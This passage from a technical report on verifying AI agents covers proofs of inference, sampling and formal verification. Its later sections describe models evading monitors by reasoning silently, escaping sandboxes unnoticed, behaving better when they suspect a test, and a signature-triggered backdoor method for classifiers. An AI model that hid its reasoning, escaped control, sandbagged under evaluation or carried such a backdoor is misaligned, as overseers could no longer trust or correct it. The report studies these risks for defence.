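If Valsorda is right, anyone able to carry out the attack could calculate h and open a commitment to any number. The supplier could prove that a commitment contained 5 even if a laboratory had signed it as a commitment to 13, so the buyer could no longer trust the proofs. Old commitments would still keep the supplier's data private, because they hide the number whatever the attacker can compute.

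The buyer can't solve this by adopting the new standards that the NSA recommends, since they cover key exchange and signatures but not zero-knowledge proofs. Aegis, for example, uses those standards for its messages, but the soundness of its Halo2 proofs depends on the same kind of assumption as Bulletproofs. Another family of proofs, zk-STARKs, relies on hash functions instead of elliptic curves. American Express puts their size at tens to hundreds of kilobytes, which would be inconvenient for a busy service but hardly matters for a single purchase of pump housings.

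### Which rules can become predicates

A proof needs a predicate, a precise yes-or-no condition on data. The condition can be a limit, a range, membership of a list, or a combination of these. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) shows how to turn such conditions into equations, which proof systems can handle. Each condition becomes an expression that equals 0 if the condition is true and is positive if it is false. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is 0 only if all of them are 0. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is 0 if any factor is 0.

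Take the rule that the supplier must use aluminium alloy 6061 or 7075 and must anodise the part. If a is the alloy's number, and s is 1 for an anodised part and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes

(a − 6061)² × (a − 7075)² + (s − 1)² = 0

The supplier could prove that its private production record satisfies this equation without revealing which alloy it used. Gabbay's method also covers calculations that repeat a step many times, so a rule can be complicated. The method is only a mathematical design so far, and the software to turn written policies into efficient proofs is still under development.

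Someone still has to translate the written rule into the equation. Gabbay warns that a proof does not show that the rule was well chosen or that the translating software is free of bugs. If the engineer who wrote the equation above had typed 7057 instead of 7075, the buyer would reject good parts and could not learn why from the proof.

Other rules are hard to express as arithmetic because people disagree about what satisfies them. Gopalakrishna gives the example of a requirement that a message be "client-appropriate". Similarly, a financial adviser must recommend products that are appropriate for the client. A firm could replace this rule with a list of conditions, such as a risk score of at most 5 and a loss limit of 10% of the client's savings, and prove that it met each one. But a product could meet them all and still be wrong for a client who is about to retire, so the proof would not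 show that the product was appropriate.

The pump buyer faces the same difficulty with "good workmanship" or "a fair price". For this reason, the AI auditing system in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs to establish well-defined facts about a model and its data, and leaves auditors to decide from these facts whether the firm complies with the law.

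A proof also cannot cover the supplier's promise to keep the drawings confidential, because no data that exist today can show what the supplier will do later.

When a language model judges whether something is appropriate, the gateway can keep an unalterable record of the model's input and answer. This record cannot prove that the judgement was right. A separate, much slower kind of proof can show that a particular model made the judgement.

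## Proving that a particular model produced an output

A proof of inference is evidence that a particular model, with fixed weights, produced a particular output from a particular input. It would let the buyer detect whether a provider had secretly replaced the model behind the supplier's agent. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, the provider can keep the weights secret.

The common view among researchers that such proofs are impractical for large models is out of date because of two systems from November 2026. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) had described the proofs as too slow for production, and *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) had said they still appeared infeasible.

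FlashProve, by Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves that outputs came from Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. This takes about 72 times the GPU time that vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text.

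Song's FlashProve-Next, a separate project from FlashProve, proves a random sample of the calculations behind a reply. Song has proved full replies only on small models, but the method, unlike FlashProve's, works with models as companies normally run them.

### One proof for each layer

A language model passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, applies a few other functions, and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer's computation separately and then links the proofs.

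1. Before serving any customer, the provider hashes the weights in pieces, then hashes those hashes together until only one remains. It publishes this last hash as its commitment to the weights.
2. The provider runs the model on the buyer's prompt and commits to the activations after every layer. Call the encoded prompt h₀ and its commitment c₀, the activations after layer 1 h₁ and their commitment c₁, and so on.
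3. For each layer k, the provider proves that it knows activations matching cₖ₋₁ and cₖ, and weights Wₖ matching the published commitment, such that hₖ = fₖ(hₖ₋₁, Wₖ). Here fₖ is the layer's calculation.
4. The buyer checks every proof. It also checks that each proof starts from the commitment on which the previous one ended, and that the last commitment matches the answer it received.

Without the matching in step 4, the provider could prove layer 5 using numbers that layer 4 never produced. Wang's software links the layers with hashes computed outside the proofs, because proving a single SHA-256 hash would add about 25,000 equations.

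With NanoZK, several machines can prove different layers at the same time, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 kilobytes. But it is slow. Proving one complete layer of a very small model took 94 seconds on an ordinary processor, and Wang projects about 14 minutes on a GPU for GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The faster systems also commit to the weights and link the layers, but they prove each layer's arithmetic more efficiently.

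### Checking a matrix product

Proof systems work in a finite field, usually the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with results that wrap around at p. A model's weights and activations must therefore first be converted to whole numbers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which every output is a long sum of products.

NanoZK writes these sums as equations in Halo2, the general-purpose proof system also planned for Aegis. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) instead uses the sumcheck protocol, as does zkLLM, an influential system from 2024. Sumcheck lets a buyer check a sum of millions of products without calculating it.

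Suppose the weights are 2, 1, 3 and 4 and the activations are 1, 1, 2 and 3. The provider claims that

2×1 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 21

The provider pairs the first term with the third and the second with the fourth, then replaces each pair of numbers u and v with u + t(v − u), which equals u when t = 0 and v when t = 1. The weights become 2 + t and 1 + 3t, and the activations become 1 + t and 1 + 2t.

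1. The provider sends g(t) = (2 + t)(1 + t) + (1 + 3t)(1 + 2t) = 3 + 8t + 7t². The buyer checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3 + 18 = 21.
2. The buyer picks a random t, say 2, and calculates g(2) = 47. The claim is now about two products instead of four: 4×3 + 7×5 = 47.
3. The provider combines these two in the same way and sends (4 + 3t)(3 + 2t) = 12 + 17t + 6t². The buyer checks that the values at 0 and 1, which are 12 and 35, add up to 47. It picks t = 5 and gets 247.
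4. Only one product is left, 19×13 = 247. The provider opens its commitments to show that the weights really combine to 19 and the activations to 13.

A provider that claimed 22 would have to send a different g in the first round. Two different quadratics agree at most at two values of t, so a t chosen at random from billions of possibilities almost certainly leaves the provider with another false claim to defend. This almost certainly continues until the last step, when checking the claim against the commitments shows that it is false. In practice, the provider derives each t from a hash using the Fiat–Shamir method.

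*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million products takes 20 rounds. If the provider first combines all the outputs at random, one such check can cover a whole matrix product.

This plain version reveals numbers such as 19 to the buyer. Zero-knowledge systems mask them with random values, but Sable does not. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal all of a model's weights, so recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

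### Looking up the other functions

Layers also use exponentials, square roots and other functions that are awkward to write as equations over whole numbers. The usual solution is a table of permitted input-output pairs. NanoZK's tables have 65,536 entries each, and the provider proves that every pair it used appears in the right table. For GELU, a function common in language models, the table's average error was 0.026%. Using the tables changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001.

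Sable checks its lookups with a single equation. Let fᵢ be the pairs the provider used, each packed into one number, tⱼ the entries in the table, and mⱼ the number of times the provider used each entry. For a random number α, the provider proves that

Σᵢ 1/(α − fᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ)

If one of the fᵢ is not in the table, nothing on the right-hand side cancels its term, and the equation fails for almost every α.

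The check misses a false pair if the provider uses it exactly p times, because its terms then add up to p/(α − f), which is 0 in a field of size p. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and a 16,384-token run needs about 700 billion lookups, more than enough for a provider to do this. Solberg therefore divides the lookups into groups of at most about 1.07 billion and checks each group separately.

The matrix products have a similar weakness, because a sum that exceeds p wraps around, which can make a false equation appear true. Sable rules this out by also proving limits on the size of the numbers.

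### From 392 milliseconds per token to 9

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Sable now proves 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds. The table converts these figures into time per token, then divides that by the number of parameters each token uses to give a time in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

| System | Model | Time per token | Picoseconds per parameter used | Zero-knowledge? |
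|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 392 ms | 30 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 15–24 ms | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 9 ms | 0.56 | Yes |

FlashProve's model is by far the largest but not the hardest to prove, because it is a mixture of experts. Each token passes through only some of its parts and uses about 16 billion of its 400 billion parameters. Sable's time varies because long texts need more work per token, while proving four texts together saves some work. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from newer GPUs. Xia and colleagues warn that published times are also for different security levels and input lengths, so small differences between systems mean little.

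FlashProve's speed gain over VerInf, an earlier system, is even larger on the same model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with Llama 4 Maverick. That is 51 seconds per token, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve takes. A start-up called Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens a second on another model, which is close to FlashProve's speed, but it has not published its code.

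FlashProve's 9 milliseconds per token is an average over many requests. Solberg notes that it handles them in batches of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each. At 111 tokens a second, a batch takes about 3 minutes 40 seconds, so a buyer would probably wait that long for the proof. The proof is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, but one commitment covers some 16 million requests.

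The buyer in the pump purchase could afford this. Solberg puts the cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 50 such requests would cost $3.20. The same overhead would be prohibitive for a company that wanted to prove every reply to millions of customers, because it would need dozens of times as many GPUs.

### The claim that a proof takes 18 days

Much of the pessimism about these proofs seems to rest on a miscalculation. *TopLoc* (2025), which presents a method that needs less computation, states that a proof for a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to generate and 18 to validate. Karvonen and colleagues repeat both numbers, but give the 23 days for commitments and the 18 for proving.

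The numbers match zkLLM's times multiplied by 2,000. zkLLM took 986 seconds to make commitments and 803 seconds to prove a forward pass, and 803 seconds × 2,000 is 18.6 days. But the 803-second proof already covered 2,048 tokens.

The provider also does not have to prove the growing text again for each new token. Once the reply is complete, one pass over it gives the model's prediction at every position, and the provider can prove that single pass in about 13 minutes at zkLLM's speed. A full proof must also check that each token follows from the prediction before it, but this adds little time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports no measurable difference in FlashProve's speed when it checked every token of the reply. The 23-day figure is just as misleading, because a provider can reuse a commitment to fixed weights for later requests.

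### What the proof covers

FlashProve and Sable prove outputs from a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each step, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order changes with the hardware and with how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different replies. A proof needs one correct answer, so the designers fix every rounding step in advance.

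The whole-number version sometimes chooses a different next token from the original. The two disagreed at 13.7% of positions for Sable's main model, and at 6.8% and 9.4% for FlashProve on two sets of text. If mismatches were independent and occurred at 6.8% of positions, fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match completely. Ticong reports that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point model matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position.

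An honest provider that runs the ordinary model therefore can't prove its replies exactly, so it also has to use the whole-number version to serve customers. Solberg wrote software for this that was slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version of the model when serving one customer at a time, and ran at 79% of that version's speed when serving 32 at once. Accuracy fell somewhat, with perplexity 8.3% higher for the main model and losses of at most 1.7 percentage points for two others on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic.

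Several other parts of a conversation may also fall outside the proof.

- **Random choices.** Models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates. FlashProve doesn't prove this step. In its standard mode it proves only that one token was the top choice, and an optional mode checks every token by a looser rule. Sable covers random choices too, and derives the randomness from a nonce that the client supplies, so the provider can't keep retrying until it gets a reply it likes.
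- **The end of the reply.** A provider could cut "anodising costs extra" off the end of a quote, and the shortened text would still pass FlashProve's check. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have.
- **Long texts.** FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, perhaps 750 words, including the prompt. The longest text Solberg proved was 16,384 tokens.
- **Private instructions.** A buyer needs the full question to check a FlashProve proof. If the supplier's prompt contains its pricing rules, the supplier must either reveal them or leave them out of what it proves. Song designed FlashProve-Next to keep such prompts secret while committing the provider to them.

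The proof also identifies the weights only by their commitment. If the model is public, anyone can calculate Sable's commitment from the published weights and compare it with the one in the proof, but if the weights are secret, the buyer has to trust the provider's claim that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern. Such a model takes little compute to run, and its proofs are valid. To rule this out, someone the buyer trusts would have to inspect the weights and confirm that the commitment matches them.

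FlashProve's designers proved its security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and wrote a slow verifier in Lean as a reference. The fast verifier gave the same results as the reference on every test proof, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code match exactly. Infobae mentions that the time taken to make a proof might reveal information about the weights.

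Both systems build their commitments from hash functions rather than elliptic curves. If elliptic curves have a weakness of the kind Valsorda suspects, a cheat might be able to forge proofs in NanoZK, which relies on a curve, but the weakness would not let them forge proofs in these two systems.

The proof arrives after the reply. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that a customer may therefore receive a falsified reply before anyone detects it. The buyer's agent can avoid harm by waiting for the proof before placing an order.

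### Proving a random sample

A provider can save work by proving only part of a calculation, as long as it cannot predict which part. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model into 163 chunks. The provider first commits to the numbers at every boundary between chunks. It then proves the first and last chunks, which connect to the prompt and the answer, and three others chosen at random.

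This took 1,259 seconds (21 minutes), and the verifier did not need the weights. But three random choices among 161 chunks have only a 1.9% chance of catching a single false chunk. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same fault, and raising it to 95% would take 160. The method works much better against large-scale cheating. If half the chunks were false, three choices would miss them all only about one time in eight.

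The random choice of chunks must also come from outside the provider. If it depends only on the provider's own commitments, a cheating provider can make false commitments, see which chunks it would have to prove, and try again until no false chunk is selected. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore want an auditor to supply a random number after the provider has committed. Their prototype isn't zero-knowledge, and it too proves a whole-number version of the model, which agreed with the original on about 85% of tokens.

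One mode of FlashProve-Next takes many more samples, so that a provider has almost no chance of passing off wrong work by retrying. If at least half of the work behind a reply is wrong, each sample has at most a 1 in 2 chance of missing the errors, and the chance that 105 samples all miss them is at most 1 in 2¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would still have less than a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of success. This mode takes 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all.

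Under this guarantee, a provider can get just under half the computation wrong in every reply without exceeding the limit. Song accepts this because common ways to save money, such as using a smaller model or compressing all the weights, affect most or all of the computation. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would need 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

In return, the provider can keep running its ordinary floating-point model, because each sampled calculation only has to be correct within a margin that allows for normal rounding. In a reduced test with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including compressed weights, skipped layers and a changed hidden prompt.

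These proofs are still slow, even with sampling. A full-strength proof of one reply from the same small model took 450 seconds on a GPU, and the whole process took about 103 times as long as writing the reply. Song suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only about 1% of them. This could deter a provider from cheating systematically, but it would do little to help a buyer that needs evidence about a particular quote.

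Anchuri and colleagues reduce proving time to milliseconds by checking a single random path through the model. The verifier picks one output number, recalculates it from the numbers that feed into it, picks one of those, and continues in this way back to the prompt. They first considered checking numbers picked from anywhere in the model, but differences between models appeared mainly in the late layers, so many of those checks would have found nothing.

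The path check always detected a model with very different behaviour, and simple attempts to forge the intermediate numbers did not fool it. But it offers no cryptographic guarantee against cleverer forgeries, and it reveals some of the model's internal numbers.

### Rerunning the model

A verifier that has the weights can check an output by running the model again. This is faster than the original run because the model can process a finished reply all at once instead of writing it token by token. The hard part is telling ordinary rounding differences from cheating.

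*TOPLOC* introduced a method in which the provider sends a fingerprint of the model's last activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier compares the fingerprint with its own run of the model, allowing small differences. In the original tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. However, Karvonen and colleagues found that, with its single threshold for all models, the method does not detect small changes such as compressed weights.

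They also identify a more basic limitation, which is that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the promised model over it and send a genuine fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

DiFR closes this gap by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. To choose a token, many systems add random noise to the model's score for each candidate and take the highest total:

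zᵢ = sᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here sᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is noise generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. The verifier calculates the same totals. If the provider's token does not have the highest total in the verifier's calculation, the gap between its total and the highest one measures how suspicious the token is. A tiny gap is probably due to rounding, while a pattern of larger gaps suggests a different model or setting.

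Honest providers matched the verifier on more than 98% of tokens. About 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model with heavily compressed weights from the original almost perfectly. The provider sends only the reply, so the method adds no overhead for the provider. Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and verifier used different GPUs, because honest results then varied more.

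Neither method keeps the model or the conversation secret from the verifier, who needs the weights and the full prompt. If the supplier's agent uses a public model, the buyer could rerun it with the seed and prompt from the supplier. If the model is secret, only its owner or an auditor with access can rerun it. Both methods also give statistical evidence rather than proof, which may be enough for spot checks but is harder to use in a dispute over a single reply.

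### Proving training and test scores

Training is much harder to prove than a reply because it repeats a larger calculation thousands of times. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small part of the model takes 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. This is about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours.

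Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, avoid this by proving how well the finished model performs instead of how the developer trained it.

1. The auditor chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts certain text, and a passing score.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test data and send them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model, reports the score and proves that the committed weights earned it.

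Fixing the model before the developer sees the test prevents the developer from training the model on it. Proving the main operations for a 512-token test on a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took under half a second. South and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that developers could use zero-knowledge proofs to certify a private model's test scores.

A proof of this kind can hint at what data the model was trained on, but does not establish it. Suppose an earlier customer suspects that the supplier trained its model on confidential documents. Acting as auditor, that customer could choose a passage from one of the documents as the test. If the model predicts the passage unusually well, it may have memorised the text.

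If a proven test score and a proof of inference share a commitment, they show that the tested model also produced the quote, as linked attestation reports do. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

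## Why a valid proof does not show that an agent is safe

Suppose the supplier has sent all the evidence the buyer could ask for. A TEE attests that the supplier's agent runs the approved software, including a filter that stops drawings from leaving. A range proof shows that the last batch was within 12 micrometres. A proof of inference shows that the promised model produced the quote, and an attested audit gives that model a high score for keeping secrets. Every check passes, and the buyer's agent is about to trust the supplier's agent with the full drawings.

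That conclusion also needs four premises.

1. The rule captures what matters to the buyer.
2. The inputs to the evidence are genuine.
3. The evidence covers everything relevant that the agent does.
4. The agent's conduct in the cases checked predicts its conduct in other cases.

If the buyer is 90% sure of each premise, and they are independent, it should be only about 66% sure that all four hold.

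### Rules that leave something out

Suppose the filter's rule forbids sending drawing files to any server outside an approved list. Another customer asks the supplier's agent whether the factory has experience with pump housings, and the agent replies with the bore, wall thickness and alloy of the buyer's new design. The agent has complied with the rule because it sent no file. A broader rule against revealing the design would require judging which descriptions reveal too much, and filters make mistakes in such judgements.

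Scaramuzza and colleagues leave an auditor to judge whether a rule is good enough. The purchase may not have an auditor, in which case the buyer's agent has to judge the rule itself.

Jin and colleagues suggest that verifiers require guardrails that the research community has accepted as best practice after testing them on shared benchmarks and trying to break them. That would help with common dangers such as toxic replies, but researchers may never give a filter for pump drawings that much attention.

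The second premise fails whenever the supplier gives false data to a sound prover, and only a trustworthy data source can fix this.

### Copies and channels without attestation

An attestation report describes one TEE. It cannot rule out that the supplier runs a copy of the agent without the filter on a second server, or that an employee passes on what the agent learns.

A supplier can also choose which evidence to show. It can ask its model for five quotes and prove the origin of only the one it prefers, or repeat an attested audit and publish the best result. If a poor model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, 20 independent attempts give it a 64% chance of passing at least once, and the attestation of that pass will still be valid.

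The buyer can't verify that no other copy exists, but it can sometimes make other copies useless. If it encrypts the drawings to a key that the approved software generated inside the TEE, a copy elsewhere can't open them unless the approved software passes them on. If the contract makes only quotes signed with such a key binding, an unattested copy can't commit the supplier to anything. Auditors can address repeated tests by numbering each attempt in a public log before it starts, so that any missing result is easy to notice.

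Keys do not stop a copy of an agent from disclosing information it can get without a key. For example, the supplier's sales staff know that a manufacturer has asked about pump housings, and another of the supplier's agents could tell a rival about the enquiry without seeing a drawing.

Even a complete record of the attested agent may not reveal its misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

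A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes this way. A log of what an agent writes down may therefore omit much of its reasoning.

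AISI also had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes (isolated environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model, a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. For the buyer, this means that a TEE could attest a complete and accurate log of the agent's actions, and the software that reads the log could still miss a leak.

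### What Rice's theorem forbids

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish, because the buyer cares about every case but has evidence about only a few. Rice's theorem is too narrow to show that nobody can ever prove an AI system safe, though people sometimes cite it for that claim.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, regardless of how its code is written.

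Suppose a checker could always decide whether at least one input makes a given program output the secret drawing. For any program P and input w, an engineer could write a new program Q that does two things.

1. It ignores its own input and runs P on w, discarding whatever P outputs.
2. If P finishes, it outputs the drawing.

Q outputs the drawing if and only if P finishes on w. The checker's result for Q would therefore determine whether P finishes on w, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input.

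This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but it still allows a proof about one particular program, or a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". It also doesn't affect checks of a single bounded run. Anyone can find out whether a program turns input x into output y within a million steps by running it for that many steps, and a proof of inference lets them check the result without rerunning the program.

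The theorem does not rule out checking a language model with fixed weights and a maximum prompt length, because such a model accepts a finite number of prompts and a checker could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

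### One run and every input

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for a whole range of inputs without testing each one. Many neural networks use neurons that compute max(0, z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Once a tool fixes which case applies to each neuron, the network becomes a linear formula that is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

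Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Their tool, Reluplex, skipped enough of the combinations to verify properties of experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 of these neurons.

Later tools handle larger networks by calculating a lower and an upper limit for each neuron's value. This is fast but imprecise. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but a tool that tracks the two copies of x separately gives a range of −1 to 1. These overestimates grow from layer to layer.

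With refinements, these tools can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they usually prove only that slight changes to one picture leave its label unchanged. Published results for language models cover small models and limited changes, such as replacing a word with a synonym. Nobody has verified a model with billions of parameters against every message that a stranger might send, and a verifier would first need a mathematical definition of what counts as revealing the drawing.

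The ordinary code around a model is a much better target for proof. Omega's policy checker, for example, compares each destination with a list of permitted servers. Engineers could prove that it never lets a message through to an unlisted server, whatever the model writes. The buyer would then have a guarantee about where the agent's messages can go, even though it could not predict their content.

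### Backdoors that no test can find

A long test can still miss a fault that somebody has hidden on purpose, such as a backdoor, which lets the holder of a secret key change a model's answer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable. Their theorems concern classifiers, which sort inputs into classes. The supplier's filter is a classifier if it uses a model to decide whether to pass or block each message.

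Let h be a classifier from honest training that answers +1 for "pass" and −1 for "block". A dishonest trainer instead produces a classifier h̃ and a key. For an input x, the holder of the key can calculate a slightly different input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h from h̃ noticeably better than by guessing.

The first theorem applies to any classifier and assumes only that a secure digital signature scheme exists. The backdoored classifier checks whether the input contains a valid signature, hidden in small details such as the last digits of its numbers. If it does, the classifier reverses h's answer. Otherwise it gives the same answer. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two classifiers differ.

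In the purchase, whoever trained the filter could change the last decimal places of a drawing's dimensions, by amounts too small to affect the part, and the filter would let the drawing out. Someone who intercepted several of these altered drawings still couldn't alter another drawing so that the filter let it out.

This theorem assumes the auditor can only send inputs and see answers. An auditor who read the code might notice the signature check. The second theorem covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of max(0, z) neurons. In this theorem, the dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

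For random Fourier features, the theorem assumes that the Continuous Learning With Errors problem is hard. That assumption depends on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the networks, the theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a certain kind of faint pattern involving only a few of many variables.

Neither theorem shows that any existing model has a backdoor, and the second does not cover large language models. But they limit what a certificate based on tests can show. Without the key, an auditor cannot feasibly devise a test on which the backdoored filter scores differently from the honest one. An attested audit would correctly tie a good score to the backdoored weights, and adding more questions would not expose the backdoor.

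Certificates of robustness, which state that small changes to an input can't change the answer, have a similar limit. Suppose a training method that normally gives robust classifiers has a backdoor of the second kind. A fast tool that certified the honest classifiers and rejected the backdoored ones would distinguish between them, which contradicts the theorem. Any fast tool must therefore certify backdoored classifiers by mistake or reject honest ones too.

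Goldwasser and colleagues also look for ways to neutralise a backdoor that nobody can find. The trainer could prove that it followed the training algorithm, using random numbers supplied by the client or generated jointly by several parties. The proof takes much more computation than the training itself, and this approach is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the trainer's expertise. A client could instead train the finished model a little further, but the signature backdoor can survive that.

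Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt the hidden signal if the client knows how large a change the backdoor needs. The pump filter could round every dimension to the nearest micrometre, but a trainer who expected this would hide the signature in larger changes.

### Models that suspect a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. A developer can arrange this deliberately, and a supplier might need only a line in its agent's system prompt to do so. Scaramuzza and colleagues recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software behaved differently under audit conditions than in normal use, and warn that an opaque AI model could hide the same deception.

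Current models also often suspect that they are being tested, without any such instruction. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave normally. Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 used tools that read the model's internal activity, and the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

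Two other experiments did measure the direction, with opposite results. In one, reported by peralice (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, models were given a task that tempts them to cheat. Adding a sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, which peralice calls very tentative, but it suggests that an obvious test could make an agent look much more honest than it is.

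In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The test and real cases matched only approximately.

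A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered more than being told that it was in a test, which made no significant difference. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of attempts where they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models the right purpose or a wrong one, the results moved substantially in opposite directions.

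An attested score may therefore overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use, and the buyer doesn't know which. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better scores in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. The buyer can therefore rely on attested scores more for comparing two suppliers' models than for estimating how often either will leak a drawing.

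More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated runs that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But OpenAI warns that a setting which convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The buyer's own trial orders are convincing because they are real, but a supplier might behave well on small orders to win a large one.

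Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems for deception, calls for giving outside evaluators access to models' internals so that they can detect awareness that a model does not express. An attested audit could provide this access without handing over the weights, but the developer would still have to ensure that the published results did not reveal the weights.

Good test results should be read with caution even when nobody finds evidence that the model was pretending. When AISI tested two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. AISI declined to conclude that they never would, because the models might have recognised the test and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

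### When a narrow guarantee is enough

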